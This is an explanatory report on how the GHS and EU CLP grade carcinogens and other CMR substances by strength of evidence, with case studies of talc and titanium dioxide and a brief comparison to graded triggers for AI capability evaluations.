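# Tying legal duties to the strength of evidence: chemical hazard categories in GHS and EU CLP, and what they suggest for AI rules

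## What evidence-based hazard categories are

Chemical hazard categories are grades that governments use to sort dangerous substances, so that anyone who handles a substance can learn from its label what harm it can do. For three kinds of harm (cancer, damage to genes and damage to reproduction), the grade records how strong the evidence is. A substance may be a "known", a "presumed" or a "suspected" cause of cancer, and other laws attach heavier or lighter duties to each grade. Tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone do serious harm can also be suggestive but inconclusive, yet under AI rules a single finding often triggers the duties that depend on those tests.

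### GHS and CLP

The grades come from the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a model scheme that a United Nations committee maintains and that has legal force only in countries that write it into law. Before the GHS, the same chemical could count as a carcinogen in one country but not in another, and exporters needed specialists to prepare a different label for each market. Governments called for a single system at the UN's 1992 environment conference. The committee approved the first version in December 2002, according to the foreword of the tenth edition, the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023). An eleventh edition came out in September 2025, but none of the main changes listed in CIRS's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025) affects the cancer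 categories.

Countries can choose which parts of the GHS to adopt. Each kind of hazard is a "building block", and so is each category within it, but a country that adopts one category should also adopt every higher one and leave the criteria unchanged. Countries also use different editions. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, followed the third edition in 2012 and moved mainly to the seventh in 2024, according to its *International Programs* page.

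The GHS has legal force in the European Union through *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as CLP, for classification, labelling and packaging. CLP has applied the GHS since 20 January 2009, according to the European Commission. Companies must classify a substance before they sell it and must label it accordingly. They classify most substances themselves (self-classification). For some, the EU sets a harmonised classification that binds every supplier. Harmonised classification focuses mainly on substances that are carcinogenic, mutagenic (damaging to genes) or toxic to reproduction (CMR), according to Annys (2025), *Concept and overview of CLP after the revision*, a presentation from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Finished medicines, cosmetics and foods fall outside CLP and have their own laws.

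### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm. Risk also depends on how much exposure there is, and the United Nations text puts the relation as a simple formula:

hazard × exposure = risk

GHS and CLP grade only the hazard of a substance, not the risk of using it. A drum of carcinogenic solvent is equally hazardous in a locked store and open on a workbench, but the risk is far greater on the bench. *Carcinogens, Germ Cell Mutagens, Reproductive Toxicants* (2025), a summary of the CLP criteria from CNRS, the French national research centre, states that a cancer classification does not indicate the level of risk that a use of the substance may carry.

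This is partly because a manufacturer knows the substance but rarely knows what every buyer will do with it. The label therefore gives the hazard, and the people on site, or the authorities that regulate them, manage exposure. With medicines, by contrast, a doctor prescribes a known dose and a drug regulator has already judged the risk at that dose acceptable, so the information given to patients describes risks.

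### What the category number ranks

In CLP a hazard class is a kind of harm, such as carcinogenicity or acute toxicity, and a category is a grade within that class. Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 defines a category as a division of criteria "specifying hazard severity". That description fits acute toxicity, where the category number indicates how dangerous the substance is, but not the CMR classes (carcinogenicity, germ cell mutagenicity and reproductive toxicity), where the number indicates how strong the evidence is.

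Acute toxicity is harm from a single dose, or from several doses within a day. The usual measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The smaller the LD50, the more potent the poison and the higher its category. The table sets the four grades that CLP uses for swallowed poisons beside the three for carcinogens. (The GHS has a fifth acute toxicity category, for weaker poisons, which the EU did not adopt.)

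| Class and category | What puts a substance there | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity 1 | LD50 up to 5 mg/kg | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| Acute toxicity 2 | LD50 above 5, up to 50 mg/kg | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| Acute toxicity 3 | LD50 above 50, up to 300 mg/kg | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| Acute toxicity 4 | LD50 above 300, up to 2,000 mg/kg | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
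| Carcinogenicity 1A | Largely human evidence | Danger | May cause cancer |
| Carcinogenicity 1B | Largely animal evidence | Danger | May cause cancer |
| Carcinogenicity 2 | Evidence not convincing enough for 1A or 1B | Warning | Suspected of causing cancer |

Ranking by potency is mechanical, as a worked example in the GHS shows. The dust of a solid kills half the test animals at 0.26 milligrams per litre of air over two hours. The criteria for inhaled poisons are based on four-hour exposures, so the classifier converts the figure: 0.26 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.13. Category 2 for dusts runs from 0.05 to 0.5 milligrams per litre, so the solid goes in Category 2.

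Asbestos, by contrast, is a Category 1A carcinogen in the EU because studies of exposed people have established that it causes cancer. The category does not depend on how much asbestos it takes to cause cancer.

If another laboratory repeats the work and gets 0.13 again, the solid stays in the same category. But a repeat can change the category of a substance that has caused malignant tumours in male rats in a single study. That study would usually count as "limited" evidence and put the substance in Category 2. If a different laboratory gets the same result, the substance can move up to Category 1B, even though its potency hasn't changed.

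So a 1A carcinogen need not be more dangerous than one in Category 2. Potency varies so much within the class that the dose causing tumours in animals can differ by a factor of up to a billion, according to ECHA guidance quoted in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy*. The best-known misreading concerns the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body, which also grades by evidence. *The meat processing exposome in Africa* notes that IARC places processed meat in its top group, together with tobacco smoke and asbestos. The shared group means that the evidence is firm in all three cases, not that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

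Some toxicologists think potency should count. *The codification of hazard* calls it inappropriate to ignore potency, and *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* proposes three bands that combine potency with the way a substance produces tumours. The GHS drafters left the question open, writing that it may be important to account for differences in potency and that methods for estimating it still needed examination. The critics are surely right that a user would want to know the potency. But if a single scale combined potency with strength of evidence, nobody could tell from the grade whether a substance ranked high because it was potent or because it had been well studied.

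### The three grades and their labels

Category 1A covers substances *known* to have the potential to cause cancer in humans, Category 1B those *presumed* to have it, and Category 2 those *suspected* of having it. Mutagens and reproductive toxicants have the same three grades, with their own criteria.

The label reduces the three grades to two. The GHS divides Category 1 into 1A and 1B, which a country may merge, and assigns one label to the whole category. Both 1A and 1B therefore carry "Danger" and "May cause cancer", while Category 2 carries "Warning" and "Suspected of causing cancer". Mutagen labels follow the same pattern, with "May cause genetic defects" for Category 1 and "Suspected of causing genetic defects" for Category 2. Very little else on a cancer label changes with the grade. The pictogram is the same, and the EU table in reachonline.eu's *Label elements for carcinogenicity*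 lists the same codes for precautions in handling, storage and disposal for both categories.

A worker who reads "May cause cancer" on a label can't tell whether the evidence came from people or from rats. The classification behind the label includes this distinction, so other laws can use it.

### Where the grades came from

The EU had three evidence grades before CLP. Directive 67/548/EEC, the older law on dangerous substances, numbered its carcinogens 1, 2 and 3, and these became 1A, 1B and 2. A "Category 2 carcinogen" in older documents that follow the directive is therefore a 1B carcinogen today. The EU directives were one of the main models for the GHS, along with US and Canadian rules and the UN's transport rules, so the grades seem to have come into the UN scheme from EU law and then returned to EU law through CLP. Annys describes the criteria for substances as similar before and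 after the change.

The terms for strength of evidence come from IARC, a research agency whose expert groups judge human and animal studies separately. "Sufficient" evidence establishes that the agent causes cancer. "Limited" evidence suggests that it does but doesn't establish it; in human studies, for example, chance or bias may still explain the result. The GHS includes IARC's definitions as background guidance, outside the agreed text. The EU gave them legal force by writing them into the annex of CLP, which reachonline.eu's *Classification criteria for substances* reproduces.

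The case for a "suspected" grade came up again when the EU debated how to identify endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. One option was to classify substances only as disruptors or non-disruptors. *Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances* records the objection that this would not alert industry, consumers or policy makers to suspected disruptors, and would differ from how the EU treats carcinogens. CLP now grades endocrine disruptors by strength of evidence too.

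### No bans and no duty to test for cancer

CLP does not ban any substance from the market. A company may sell a Category 1A carcinogen if the classification, label and packaging are right, unless another law forbids it. The nearest thing to a ban is a provision in the recent revision that prohibits selling CMR substances through refill stations, where customers fill their own containers. The bans and most of the other heavy duties are in separate laws that refer to CLP's categories.

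CLP also doesn't require anyone to test for cancer. Under Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008, a company must test for physical hazards such as flammability if it lacks adequate data. For health hazards, it may run new tests, but only after it has exhausted every other source of information. The regulation also forbids tests on humans for its purposes, so the human evidence behind a 1A classification comes mostly from people already exposed through work, medicines or accidents. REACH, the EU's main law on the registration and control of chemicals, can require animal studies, but CLP classifications are based on whatever evidence exists.

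This makes a missing cancer label hard to interpret. The decision chart that accompanies the GHS has two outcomes for substances that get no category. A substance is "not classified" if its data do not meet the criteria, and "classification not possible" applies if there are no data on cancer. Neither outcome puts a cancer warning on the can, so the buyer cannot tell them apart.

### The corresponding terms in AI

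The AI counterpart of a toxicity study is the model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do. Evaluators might ask the model questions about dangerous viruses or have it try to break into a practice computer network. They might also compare how well people do a task with and without the model, and the difference is the model's "uplift". A capability threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. Such a threshold is usually a yes-or-no trigger. Someone decides whether the model has reached it, and the duties apply in full or not at all. With a graded trigger, whoever decides would also judge how strong the evidence from the evaluations is, and lighter duties would apply if the ability were only suspected. Level of ability and strength of evidence are separate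 scales, as potency and evidence are for chemicals. For example, evaluators might have excellent evidence of a modest ability, or only a few worrying results that hint at a grave one.

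## How to grade the evidence and choose a category

The criteria for carcinogens are in section 3.6 of Annex I to CLP, which reachonline.eu reproduces. They run to only a few pages and leave a good deal to the judgement of whoever applies them. The classifier collects the existing studies, grades the human and animal evidence separately, considers other facts that raise or lower concern, and then chooses Category 1A, 1B, 2 or no category. (Mixtures have their own rules, which depend mostly on how much of a classified ingredient they contain.)

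### Collecting the studies

The classifier has to use all existing data from reliable studies, including acceptable unpublished data. Most studies of people are cohort or case-control studies. In a cohort study, researchers follow a group exposed to the substance, such as workers at a mine, and compare its cancer rate with that of unexposed people. In a case-control study, they start with people who already have the cancer and compare their past exposure with that of people who don't. The standard animal test is a two-year study in rats or mice, with groups given different doses and an untreated control group.

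Studies with negative results also count. A Dutch expert committee that proposes classifications for workplace substances follows the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Guideline for the classification of carcinogenic substances* (2023), which applies the CLP criteria. The guideline allows the committee to choose Category 2 for a substance with two positive animal studies if other studies were negative.

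### Grading the human studies

Suppose that people exposed to a substance get more cancer than other people. The substance may be the cause, but there are three other possible explanations:

- **Chance.** A few extra cases in a small group may mean nothing.
- **Bias.** The way researchers gathered the data may have distorted the result. Cancer patients who have searched their memories for a cause may report an exposure that healthy people forget.
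- **Confounding.** Something else that goes along with the exposure may be the real cause. Miners who breathe a dust may also smoke more than their neighbours.

Human evidence is "sufficient" if researchers could rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but at least one of the three remains a possible explanation. IARC also has a lower grade, "inadequate", which the CLP annex does not reproduce.

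### Grading the animal studies

Animal evidence is usually "sufficient" when tumours appear in two species, or in two independent studies of one species carried out at different times, in different laboratories or under different protocols. The tumours must be malignant, or a suitable combination of malignant and benign.

A single study can be enough if it is well conducted and both sexes develop tumours. A single study in one sex can also be enough if it has striking results, such as a very high tumour rate, a rare type of tumour, tumours at an unusually young age or strong findings at several sites in the body.

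Evidence is "limited" if it suggests an effect but comes from only one experiment, if doubts remain about how researchers designed or ran the study, if the only tumours are benign, or if the substance only promotes tumours in a narrow range of tissues.

### Facts that raise or lower concern

In CLP's terms, these grades measure the *strength* of evidence. The classifier then combines them with everything else relevant to human cancer to judge the overall *weight* of evidence. The annex lists eleven factors to consider and states that a full list would be very long.

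If a tumour is common in untreated animals, a modest excess among treated animals may be due to chance. Tumours at several sites, or tumours that appear earlier than usual, add to concern.

The dose and route used in the test also matter. A dose high enough to kill cells makes the surviving cells divide rapidly to replace them, which can lead to tumours that a lower dose would not cause. The Dutch committee may keep a substance in Category 2 if the tumours appeared only after injection into a vein or the abdomen, because people are rarely exposed to workplace chemicals that way.

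The last factor is the mode of action, the chain of biological events that leads from exposure to a tumour. Some chains operate in rodents but not in people, which lowers concern. Concern rises if the substance damages genes, because genetic changes are central to how cancer develops.

The annex generally requires more complete information to lower concern than to raise it. Animal tumours count as relevant to people by default, and under the criteria that CNRS compiled, a classifier may set them aside only on "strong evidence" that the mechanism does not apply to humans. Similarly, a supplier may limit the warning to one route of exposure, such as inhalation, only after conclusive proof that no other route causes the hazard.

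The annex gives no reason for this rule. A likely reason is that a missing warning may harm users' health, which is worse than the seller losing money over an unnecessary one. A practical weakness of the rule is that a company can know it needs strong evidence but not know what would count. Companies often submit data on how rodent tumours form, but JRC, the European Commission's research service, notes a lack of guidance or standard approaches for dealing with such data.

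### Choosing the category

The grid below shows how the annex's text combines the two grades, though the annex itself contains no grid. The grid's entries are starting points, which the other factors can shift.

| | Sufficient animal evidence | Limited animal evidence | Weaker or no animal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient human evidence** | 1A | 1A | 1A |
| **Limited human evidence** | 1B | 2, or 1B case by case | 2 |
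| **Weaker or no human evidence** | 1B | 2 | No category |

The middle cell needs the most judgement. Limited human evidence on its own would support only Category 2, as would limited animal evidence, but experts may decide that the two together justify 1B. This makes sense when the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. For example, smoking might explain the tumours in a human study but can't explain those in laboratory rats, while the human study avoids the question of whether results in rats apply to people.

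The Dutch guideline departs from the grid in two ways. The committee may put a substance in 1A on limited human evidence if there is also sufficient animal evidence, although the CLP text requires human studies that establish causation. In exceptional cases, it may also choose 1B when tumours appear in only one species, if there is substantial supporting evidence such as gene damage, benign tumours in a second species or a close chemical resemblance to a known carcinogen.

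### One invented substance in five states of evidence

Solvent X is a hypothetical degreaser, and at first the only evidence comes from one rat study. Male rats at the top dose developed malignant liver tumours, and females did not. One experiment in one sex is limited evidence, so Solvent X goes in Category 2.

A different laboratory then tests mice, which also develop malignant liver tumours. Because two species are affected, the animal evidence is sufficient and Solvent X moves to 1B, though nobody has yet studied exposed people.

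The manufacturer pays for research into the mechanism, which finds that Solvent X activates a receptor that makes rodent liver cells multiply. Rats and mice bred without the receptor get no tumours, human liver cells do not multiply when exposed, and tests for gene damage are negative. If the classifiers accept this as strong evidence that the mechanism is irrelevant to people, Solvent X loses its cancer classification. If the research had covered only mice, the rat tumours would remain unexplained, and the classifiers would probably keep Solvent X in 1B or lower it to 2.

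A cohort study then finds that workers at the plant that makes Solvent X have twice the expected rate of liver cancer. They also handled vinyl chloride, a known cause of liver cancer, so the link with Solvent X is credible but confounded. The human evidence is therefore limited, and the substance returns to Category 2. A classifier who now doubts the rodent research, which had suggested that people would be safe, has grounds for going back to 1B.

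The fifth piece of evidence is a large cohort study from a plant that never used vinyl chloride. Risk again doubles, and it rises with years of exposure. The researchers have records of the workers' drinking and hepatitis infections, and these do not explain the increase. The human evidence is now sufficient, and Solvent X goes in 1A. The rodent mechanism no longer matters, because the solvent evidently causes cancer in people in some other way.

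The solvent therefore went from category 2 to 1B, then to no category, back to 2 and finally to 1A. While it had no category, users saw no cancer warning even though it caused cancer. Requiring strong evidence makes that mistake less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Classifying an untested substance from a relative

A substance can get a category even if nobody has tested it for cancer. The annex allows classifiers to use tumour data from a substance with a similar molecule if other important facts give substantial support. Its example is a family of dyes related to benzidine, a chemical that causes bladder cancer in people. The body can break some of these dyes down and release benzidine, so a person exposed to them is also exposed to the carcinogen.

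The shared breakdown product matters more here than the similar structure. Small changes to a molecule can alter what it does in the body, so similar structures alone would be a weak basis for a classification. With enough supporting evidence, a substance that has never been tested for cancer can go in any of the three categories, even 1A, which is for substances "known" to cause cancer.

### Mutagens, reproductive toxicants and endocrine disruptors

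Other hazard classes use the same words but define them by different tests. For germ cell mutagens, substances that cause genetic changes people can pass on to their children, Category 1A ("known") requires positive evidence from studies of human populations. According to the Health Council of the Netherlands, such studies have never produced enough evidence to put a substance in 1A. This evidence is hard to get because inherited diseases mostly have unknown origins and vary between populations, and one chemical would probably not cause one recognisable disorder. In practice, 1B is therefore the highest category a mutagen can reach.

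Reproductive toxicity covers harm to fertility and sexual function in adults and harm to the development of their offspring. Category 1A again depends largely on human evidence and 1B largely on animal evidence. The main difficulty is distinguishing a specific effect on reproduction from general poisoning. A pregnant rat that is too sick to eat may have underweight pups whether or not the substance affects development directly. For 1B, the animal data must give clear evidence of a reproductive effect that is not a secondary result of other toxicity. If the mechanism raises doubt about whether the effect is relevant to humans, Category 2 may be more appropriate. A separate classification covers harm to babies through breast milk.

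Endocrine disruptors have only two categories, "known or presumed" (Category 1) and "suspected" (Category 2). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) created them, with one set for human health and another for the environment. For human health, classifiers look for three things:

- the substance acts on the hormone system;
- it has an adverse effect in an intact organism or its descendants;
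- a biologically plausible link connects the two.

Both categories need evidence on all three points, and Category 2 is for evidence that is not convincing enough for Category 1. The link can rest on general biological knowledge, without data on the particular substance.

For hormonal effects, the regulation is more explicit than the cancer criteria about how to treat doubts about relevance to people. "Serious doubt" may move a substance from Category 1 to Category 2, and only evidence "conclusively demonstrating" that the effect is not relevant to people removes the substance from the hazard class. If the researchers on Solvent X had been dealing with a hormonal effect, they would have had a defined option between full classification and none.

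HEAL's *Identification of EDs under CLP* (2021), a proposal from a coalition of health and environmental groups, called for three categories of endocrine disruptor ("known", "presumed" and "suspected"), partly because data on hormonal effects are often missing. The EU adopted two categories instead, which have applied to new substances since May 2025 and to those already on the market since 1 November 2026. BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute, explains that these categories are an EU addition and are not part of the UN's GHS.

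The same regulation introduced a class for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substances, which break down slowly and build up in living things, but gave it no "suspected" grade. The Commission reasoned that the existing criteria already required strong evidence, and that a lower grade based on rough screening data would classify too many substances. For each kind of harm, the Commission chose whether to grade by evidence, and it thought a lower grade was useful for hormone disruption, where evidence varies widely.

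### Talc: three results from nearly the same evidence

Talc is a soft mineral used in paper, paint, tablets and body powder. Dutch authorities proposed that the EU classify asbestos-free talc as a Category 2 carcinogen. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC), the ECHA committee that gives scientific opinions on harmonised classifications, chose Category 1B in September 2024, according to the EU's food safety authority (EFSA, 2025). In January 2026, Great Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), decided that talc should have no cancer category. *Agency technical report on the classification and labelling of talc* (HSE, 2026) sets out both HSE's and RAC's reasoning. Britain kept the CLP cancer criteria when it left the EU, so all three bodies applied the same test.

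The main animal evidence is a 1993 study in which the US National Toxicology Program had rats and mice breathe talc dust. Lung tumours appeared in 13 of the 50 female rats exposed to the higher concentration, compared with 1 of 50 unexposed females. Neither male rats nor mice showed such an increase. The researchers exposed the female rats for 122 weeks instead of the usual two years, and the first malignant lung tumour appeared on day 828, about three months after a standard study would have ended.

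RAC and HSE interpreted this differently. A rat that breathes in enough of almost any fine dust may become unable to clear its lungs, and the resulting inflammation can cause tumours whatever the dust is made of. (The same problem came up in the EU court case over titanium dioxide, a white pigment.) RAC doubted that this explained the talc tumours, because male rats had more talc in their lungs than females but no excess of tumours. HSE agreed that the data could not settle whether the lungs were overloaded, but noted that several effects were consistent with overload. It also questioned whether tumours so late in life were relevant, and called the lung tumours "some limited evidence".

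A second set of tumours, in the adrenal glands, shows how much the background rate can matter. They appeared in 37 of 47 male rats at the higher concentration, but also in 26 of 49 that breathed no talc. RAC gave them little weight and HSE gave them none. IARC, however, included them among its reasons for calling the animal evidence sufficient.

The human evidence concerns ovarian cancer in women who used talc powder on the genital area. Pooled analyses found a 20 to 30% increase in risk. Most case-control studies found an association, but the four cohort studies individually did not. RAC called the human evidence limited because it could not rule out bias and confounding. HSE called it "very limited".

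Asbestos is the main suspected confounder because it causes ovarian cancer and often occurs near talc deposits, and older tests could miss contamination below 0.5%. One pooled analysis found a relative risk of 1.18 for earlier talc use and 1.31 for later use. This gives some reason to doubt that asbestos explains the association, since one would expect a higher risk from the older, more contaminated powders. But US officials still found asbestos in some products in 2019, and IARC's experts could not rule out contamination even in the more recent studies. Women may also have misremembered their talc use. HSE cites a reanalysis of the largest case-control study under seven assumptions about how accurate their recall was, and a clear increase in risk remained under only one.

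IARC also reviewed talc in 2024 and classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", based on limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence on mechanisms (*Carcinogenicity of talc and acrylonitrile*). In 2010 it had found asbestos-free talc "not classifiable", except for genital use of body powder, which it called "possibly carcinogenic". Korchevskiy and Wylie (2025) argue that the change came from IARC's methods and preferences rather than new data. They grade the animal evidence as limited at most and the human evidence as inadequate.

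Category 2 seems the easiest of the three classifications to defend from the text. HSE itself accepted that tumours in one sex of one species could justify it. HSE chose no category partly because of the absence of tumours in males and mice, but that absence is also a reason the evidence was only limited. The annex allows the same fact to count twice, since it mentions species and sex both in the grading and among the additional factors. But this makes the outcome depend heavily on how much a classifier chooses to discount the evidence. RAC's 1B needs more support than the rat tumours alone would usually give, so it depends largely on how convincing one finds the ovarian studies.

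Better definitions would help only a little here. The experts knew what "limited" meant and largely agreed on what the studies had found. They disagreed about whether late tumours count, whether dust overload was a sufficient explanation and how much asbestos undermined the human data.

### What "unclassified" can mean

RAC did not restrict its talc classification to inhalation or genital use. Its reason, quoted in EFSA's *Call for data for Talc E 553b* for a review of talc as a food additive, was that it lacked data "conclusively demonstrating the lack of carcinogenicity via other routes". The proposed warning therefore covers swallowing too, although no reliable study has shown that swallowed talc causes cancer.

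So gaps in the data count against a substance once it has been classified, but help it before then. An untested substance carries no warning if no similar chemical is known to be hazardous, just like a substance that careful studies have cleared, and this can give a manufacturer a reason not to test. Substances that cause tumours in animals are also unclassified if those tumours aren't relevant to people, and talc will be too if Britain follows HSE's advice.

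The Dutch committee avoids the problem by adding two categories that EU law does not have. Category 3 means that the data are insufficient to judge, and Category 4 means that the substance is probably not carcinogenic to people. Category 4 requires sufficient data from both human and animal studies, and either no tumours linked to exposure or animal tumours that are irrelevant to people. A substance with no studies stays in Category 3, which makes it clear that the question is still open.

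The US has a partial remedy. Suppliers there must mention certain positive studies even if the overall evidence doesn't justify a category, according to SCHC-OSHA Alliance's *Carcinogenicity* (2025), an information sheet from a partnership between OSHA and a society of hazard communication specialists. Studies that are scientifically sound and have statistically significant findings must go in the safety data sheet, the detailed document that accompanies a hazardous chemical. Buyers can then see that there was a worrying result, but if the sheet mentions none, they can't tell from this rule whether anyone tested the chemical for cancer.

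## Who assigns the category and how it is challenged

A substance's category depends partly on who assigns it. Three bodies read much the same evidence on talc, and each reached a different result. In the EU, the supplier usually assigns the category, but the European Commission does so for a few thousand substances, on the advice of the Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC).

### Self-classification

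A company that makes or imports a hazardous substance applies the criteria to the data it has, labels the substance and notifies ECHA, which publishes the classification in an online inventory. Nobody has to approve the category first. ECHA does not verify the entries, according to *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV).

The inventory opened with records on more than 90,000 substances, according to ECHA (2012). A year later, about 25% of substances had conflicting entries, according to slides from ECHA (2013). That share probably understates how often companies disagree, because a substance with a single notifier can't have conflicting entries. DGUV says most substances in the inventory have numerous different classifications.

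Some of these differences are legitimate. *How to notify*, from the Swiss chemicals authority (Anmeldestelle Chemikalien), lists three possible reasons for them: the products contain different impurities, the companies interpret the data differently, or they interpret the rules differently.

Companies may also hold different data. Suppose one supplier of the imaginary Solvent X knows only the published rat study and chooses Category 2, while a competitor also has an unpublished mouse study and chooses 1B. The same liquid then carries "Warning" on one drum and "Danger" on the other. The second supplier may lose customers to the first, which gives companies a reason to choose the less severe category when the evidence is unclear. CLP requires notifiers of the same substance to "make every effort" to agree on an entry, but it does not require them to reach agreement.

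### Harmonised classification

Under Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008, substances that meet the criteria for any CMR category should normally get a harmonised classification. So should substances that cause allergic reactions in the airways, and the active ingredients of pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants and rat poison). Authorities can add other hazards case by case if they show a need.

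The procedure has five steps. The dates below are for titanium dioxide and come mostly from the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

1. **Dossier.** A national authority, or in some cases a company, sends ECHA a proposal with the supporting evidence. The French health and safety agency ANSES did this in May 2016.
2. **Public consultation.** ECHA publishes the dossier and invites comments, in this case from 31 May to 15 July 2016. It received 514, and the companies and trade associations that commented all opposed any classification.
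3. **RAC opinion.** RAC compares the evidence and the comments with the criteria. It first discussed titanium dioxide in March 2017 and adopted its opinion on 14 September 2017.
4. **Commission act.** The Commission drafts a regulation, consults on it and makes the final decision. It consulted in early 2019, and the regulation is dated 4 October 2019 but came out in February 2020.
5. **Transition.** Suppliers get time to change their labels, in this case until 1 October 2021.

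RAC finished its scientific assessment about 16 months after receiving the dossier, and the regulation came out almost two and a half years later, so the assessment was not the main cause of delay.

More than five years passed between the dossier and the deadline for new labels, which seems to be normal. In *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification*, Kättström, Beronius and colleagues (2024) report that the process takes six to seven years per substance and that 48 substances received harmonised classifications in 2020. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has the latest figures, with 95 proposals in progress and 41 RAC opinions adopted during 2025. An opinion is not yet a classification, so the 2020 and 2025 figures aren't directly comparable, but there is no sign of a large increase in output.

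ECHA warned that the number of substances that need harmonised classification had tripled in about a year, as reported in Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *Risk management can begin for 300*. ECHA's 2026 review of the system, summarised by Certifico, lists the growing workload of its scientific committees as a limitation.

### What each route gains and loses

| | Self-classification | Harmonised classification |
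|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Before the first sale | Six to seven years |
| **Coverage** | About 7 million notified classifications | Just over 4,400 classifications |
| **Consistency** | Suppliers may choose different categories | One category binds every supplier |
| **Outside scrutiny** | None required before sale | Public comments, RAC, the Commission and the courts |

The coverage figures come from Transition Pathways Platform's *ECHA launches revamped Classification and Labelling Inventory*. They exaggerate the gap, since many companies may notify the same substance, but it is still very large. An earlier ECHA check found over a thousand CMR substances that might need further action such as harmonised classification, according to CosmeticOBS's *ECHA is prioritising CMR*, a cosmetics news report. At 48 a year, working through those alone would take more than 20 years.

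The same check found that, where a harmonised classification exists, about 97% of companies' notifications matched the binding category. Some older entries are only minimum classifications, and a supplier with evidence of a more severe hazard must assign a more severe category.

A law whose duties apply only to substances with a harmonised classification gives companies certainty, but it does not cover dangerous substances still waiting for a decision. Kättström and colleagues found only four EU laws with duties of this kind, including the one on cosmetics. Most duties apply to any substance that meets the criteria. This protects people sooner, but two suppliers of the same substance may follow different rules.

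Harmonised classification also makes mistakes more widespread. If RAC misreads a study, every EU label for that substance is wrong, not just one company's. One successful lawsuit can remove the classification for everyone, as happened with titanium dioxide.

### Titanium dioxide: from 1B to Category 2

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, paper, cosmetics, medicines and toys. France proposed to put it in Category 1B. It limited the proposal to inhalation because it found no good evidence that the pigment causes cancer when swallowed or left on the skin. Studies of exposed workers didn't suggest a link with cancer, though France noted weaknesses in all of them.

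The case therefore depended on rats. ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017), which is RAC's opinion, compares two main inhalation studies:

| | Lee and colleagues, 1985 | Heinrich and colleagues, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rats** | Males and females | Females only |
| **Dust in the air** | 10, 50 or 250 mg per cubic metre | About 10 mg per cubic metre, finer particles |
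| **Exposure** | 6 hours a day, 5 days a week, for 2 years | 18 hours a day, 5 days a week, for 2 years |
| **Main result** | Benign lung tumours in 12 of 77 males and 13 of 74 females at the top concentration | Malignant lung tumours of one type in 13 of 100 |
| **Unexposed rats** | 2 of 79 males, 0 of 77 females | 1 of 217 |

Industry argued that results at 250 milligrams shouldn't count because the concentration was far too high. The Heinrich study had weaknesses too. It used a single concentration, which varied during the experiment, and mice in the same study showed no increase in tumours. France itself scored the study low for reliability, but considered it relevant because its results fitted those of other studies, including experiments in which researchers put the dust directly into rats' windpipes.

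RAC viewed the Heinrich study more favourably and called it sufficiently reliable. But according to ECHA's *Titanium dioxide proposed to be classified as suspected of causing cancer*, RAC found too little evidence for Category 1B and chose Category 2. The Commission followed this advice for powders in which at least 1% of the particles are no more than 10 micrometres across.

Of the two studies, only the Heinrich study found a clear increase in malignant tumours, so the classification depended heavily on whether its results were reliable.

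### Particle density and lung overload

Macrophages are cells that clear dust from the lungs by engulfing it. The overload at issue with talc begins when these cells fill up. In the Heinrich study, exposed rats took about a year to clear half of a dose of test particles, compared with two to three months for unexposed rats. International test guidance discourages concentrations that make this take longer than about a year, so the study was right at the limit. RAC pointed out that the guidance gives no specific justification for that limit.

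RAC also turned to a model of overload that Morrow had proposed. In this model, clearance slows significantly when particles fill about 6% of the macrophages' volume, and it almost stops at about 60%. The model needs the volume of the dust, but the researchers had reported its mass, about 40 milligrams per lung. RAC therefore needed a density:

volume = mass ÷ density

RAC used the density of single, solid particles in its calculation. But very fine particles tend to stick together in clumps, and the gaps in a clump make it take up more room than the same mass of solid material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the solid weighs 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre and the clumps weigh 2. Then 40 milligrams of dust fills 10 cubic millimetres at the first density and 20 at the second. The dust would take up twice as much room in the lungs as RAC had calculated, so an overload that seemed acceptable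 might not be.

### What judges may review

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued the Commission. On 23 November 2022 the General Court, the EU court that hears such cases first, annulled the classification. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the judges found that RAC had ignored the lower density of the clumps, which made its view that the overload was acceptable "implausible". Because the Commission had relied on RAC, it had made the same "manifest error", one of the few grounds on which EU judges may overturn a decision about complex science.

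France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In February 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta sided with them in an independent, non-binding opinion to the court. Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025), a law firm's analysis, quotes her view that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta argued that RAC knew the particles clump and that the General Court had simply disagreed with RAC's interpretation of that fact. She accepted that RAC had not clearly explained its choice of density, but did not think this proved that RAC had overlooked anything.

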